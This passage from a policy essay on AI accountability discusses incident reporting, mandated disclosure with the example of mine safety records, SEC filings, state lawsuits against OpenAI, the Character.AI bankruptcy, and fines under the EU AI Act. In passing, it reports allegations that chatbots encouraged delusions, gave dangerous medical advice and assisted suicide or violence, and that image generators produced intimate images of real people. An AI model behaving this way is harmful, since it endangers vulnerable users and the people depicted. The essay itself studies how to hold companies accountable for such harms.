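In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain serious incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind misses too much alone. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare, for example, left out many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They also want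 an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without the power to regulate airlines.

Public reporting would help with harms that a company overlooks, as OpenAI overlooked its users' delusions. But people seldom complain to the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A public channel would therefore work better if companies also had to pass on the serious complaints they receive. The channel would need staff to sort the reports and an agreed way of classifying them, since a large number of complaints about rude chatbots could make the few that matter hard to find.

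### What happened when mines published their safety records

Publicity can have effects that confidential reporting cannot, and US mines provide unusually good evidence of this. In 2010 Congress required mine operators that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their US mines' safety records in those reports. The mine safety regulator already published the same records on its website, so the rule changed only where people would see them.

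Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. The rule reduced injuries by about 13% and inspectors' citations for safety violations by about 11%. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some productivity for the extra safety.

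Companies might have reported fewer injuries without preventing any, but they could not so easily have reduced citations, which government inspectors issue. A more serious doubt is that investors and inspectors may have watched listed companies more closely anyway, because an explosion had killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine a few months before Congress acted. The researchers tested for this and concluded that wider circulation of the records explained the improvement better than other changes around the same time.

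The miners were mostly employees or contractors, not customers, so the usual threat of lost sales did little to protect them. Disclosure seems to have helped by showing the figures to investors, and perhaps to executives, who must sign the reports.

AI companies have no equivalent record yet. Mines count injuries in a standard way, and federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. If an AI company had to publish the number of harmful conversations on its service, it could lower the number by searching less carefully. Public reporting therefore suits harms that someone else can count, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, while confidential reporting suits near misses that only staff know about. A death or serious injury should not stay confidential just because a company volunteered the report.

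### Telling investors about harm to other people

The mine rule is a small example of what accountants call double materiality, under which a company discloses both the risks its investors face and the harm it may do to others. Ordinary US securities law requires only the first. The argument for adding the second is that companies might face greater consequences for harming public information or democratic processes if investors, staff and campaigners could see that harm in company filings, which almost never mention it.

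Europe's experience suggests the effect could be modest. EU sustainability rules already require companies to assess double materiality on ten topics, but none specifically concerns AI. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research showing that companies under those rules are less likely to treat harm to local communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. A company that decides for itself which harms are material may still leave out harm to people who neither work for it nor buy from it.

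*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower disclosure rule for AI incidents, similar to the existing one for cyberattacks. Since 2023, US-listed companies have had to announce a material cyberattack in a filing called Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they almost exclusively concerned business matters such as partnerships and financial results.

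An AI item would make some failures public sooner and identify the company responsible. But Strauss and colleagues would still require companies to report only failures that matter to investors, such as major outages and errors that force a company to compensate many customers. Under their rule, Google would have had no reason to report the loss of traffic to Turkish news sites. Companies without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI, would be exempt unless Congress made it harder for large companies to stay private, which Strauss and colleagues also recommend.

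The usual objection to going further is that the SEC's job is to protect investors, and other agencies should protect everyone else. Adding social harms to filings could also make them longer without making them more useful. The SEC has so far declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules. The mine rule shows that Congress can order disclosure for the sake of workers, but it covers one industry with agreed statistics. A public register run by an AI regulator would fit the purpose better and could include private companies, though it might get less attention than financial reports do.

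### How courts turn harm into cost

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that customers ignore. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. In November California sued it over the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times.

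States have an advantage over private victims. A family suing over a death generally has to show that the chatbot helped cause it, while a state suing for deception usually has to show only that the company misled the public. Consumer law may also allow a penalty for each violation. In California the maximum is $2,500, so a court that found 100,000 violations could impose up to $250 million.

Character.AI shows how large the losses around such cases can become. The company sold companion chatbots, and a mother sued it after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a court let her case proceed, and other families sued too. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to the company, a buyer won its platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

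We can't tell how much of that fall came from the lawsuits, because rivals offered similar products and the company had lost much of its appeal to teenagers. But other developers have presumably noticed, which is how a lawsuit affects the sixth step, where managers take precautions before a release.

The bankruptcy also shows where liability fails. A company cannot pay more than it has, which caps the legal cost it fears (F in the precaution rule). If 20 families each won $10 million from a company with $32 million, they would receive at most 16 cents on the dollar, and less if other creditors were paid first. A small company deciding whether to spend money on safety therefore has little reason to care whether a failure would cause $50 million or $500 million of harm.

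Private suits also favour identifiable victims. Parents can name their child and show a court the conversation, but someone whose risk of ordinary depression rose slightly has no comparable evidence. Even the states' complaints rely heavily on children and deaths, which make a stronger case before a jury.

Courts have sometimes let victims seek damages without identifying which company harmed them. In a 1980 California Supreme Court case, daughters of women who had taken DES, a pregnancy drug, could no longer tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Judges could conceivably do the same for a fraud victim who cannot tell which company's model cloned a voice, but the victim would still have to show that an AI model was involved.

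### Fines for harm without an identifiable victim

A regulator can charge a company for the harm its product causes without knowing which people were harmed, as long as it can estimate how many. Suppose monitoring shows 500 extra breakdowns among ten million users, and society values the harm from each at $200,000. A charge of $100 million would make the company bear that cost.

Somebody would have to do the monitoring. After Vioxx, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration in 2007 to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for side effects. An equivalent for AI would have to combine health records with information about who used which model. Such a system would be expensive and could seriously invade people's privacy unless they consented or an independent body held the data. California has taken the smaller step of requiring operators of companion chatbots to report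 each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports won't show whether the chatbots caused the crises, but they will let outsiders see whether the number of referrals is changing.

The $500 million diffuse harm from the precaution rule had a 20% chance of becoming public and then a 10% chance that people traced it to the company. Without monitoring, the company would be fined only 2% of the time, so the fine would have to be $25 billion for the expected fine to equal the harm. The highest fines under the EU AI Act are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, so a company would need a turnover of about $357 billion to be fined that much. If monitoring raised the chance of detection from 2% to 50%, a $1 billion fine would be enough, and the Act would allow that fine for a company with a turnover of about $14 billion.

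Fines work best when a harm is easy to detect but customers don't mind it. Grok's images of real people were an example. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A breach can bring the 7% fine, however popular the feature is. But the law defines these images by intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of Grok's bikini pictures might still be legal under it.

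### Would these duties do more harm than good?

Compliance costs money that a company could otherwise spend on safety. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the recent changes mostly postponed this problem instead of fixing it. Compliance burdens smaller companies most, because writing a procedure costs a company with 50 employees much the same as one with 50,000. The EU has responded with simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for companies that have fewer than 750 employees and fall within certain financial limits.

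Reporting duties can also put lawyers in charge of describing failures. Wei and Heim cite research on how US carmakers responded when it was unclear which safety documents they had to give the regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed, answered in confusing language and insisted that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified. AI companies could exploit a vague word such as "serious" in the same way. A list of reportable events would leave less room for argument, but it would miss any failure nobody had foreseen.

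Evidence from data breaches suggests that requiring companies to report problems can add something to reputation and existing law, even when the companies already have customers to lose. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average when US states made companies report breaches to the attorney general. Some states had excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. Some critics think that reputation and existing law already do enough, and the argument against product liability gives this view some support for popular products whose faults customers can see.

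Much of the burden also comes from overlap between laws, which governments could reduce without weakening any duty. From January, a company that loses control of a model may have to tell New York within 72 hours, California within 15 days and the EU "without undue delay", each under a different definition. In the United States, a company that spills oil or chemicals can call a single Coast Guard centre, which passes the report to the agencies that need it. Wei and Heim suggest that a similar system would simplify reporting.
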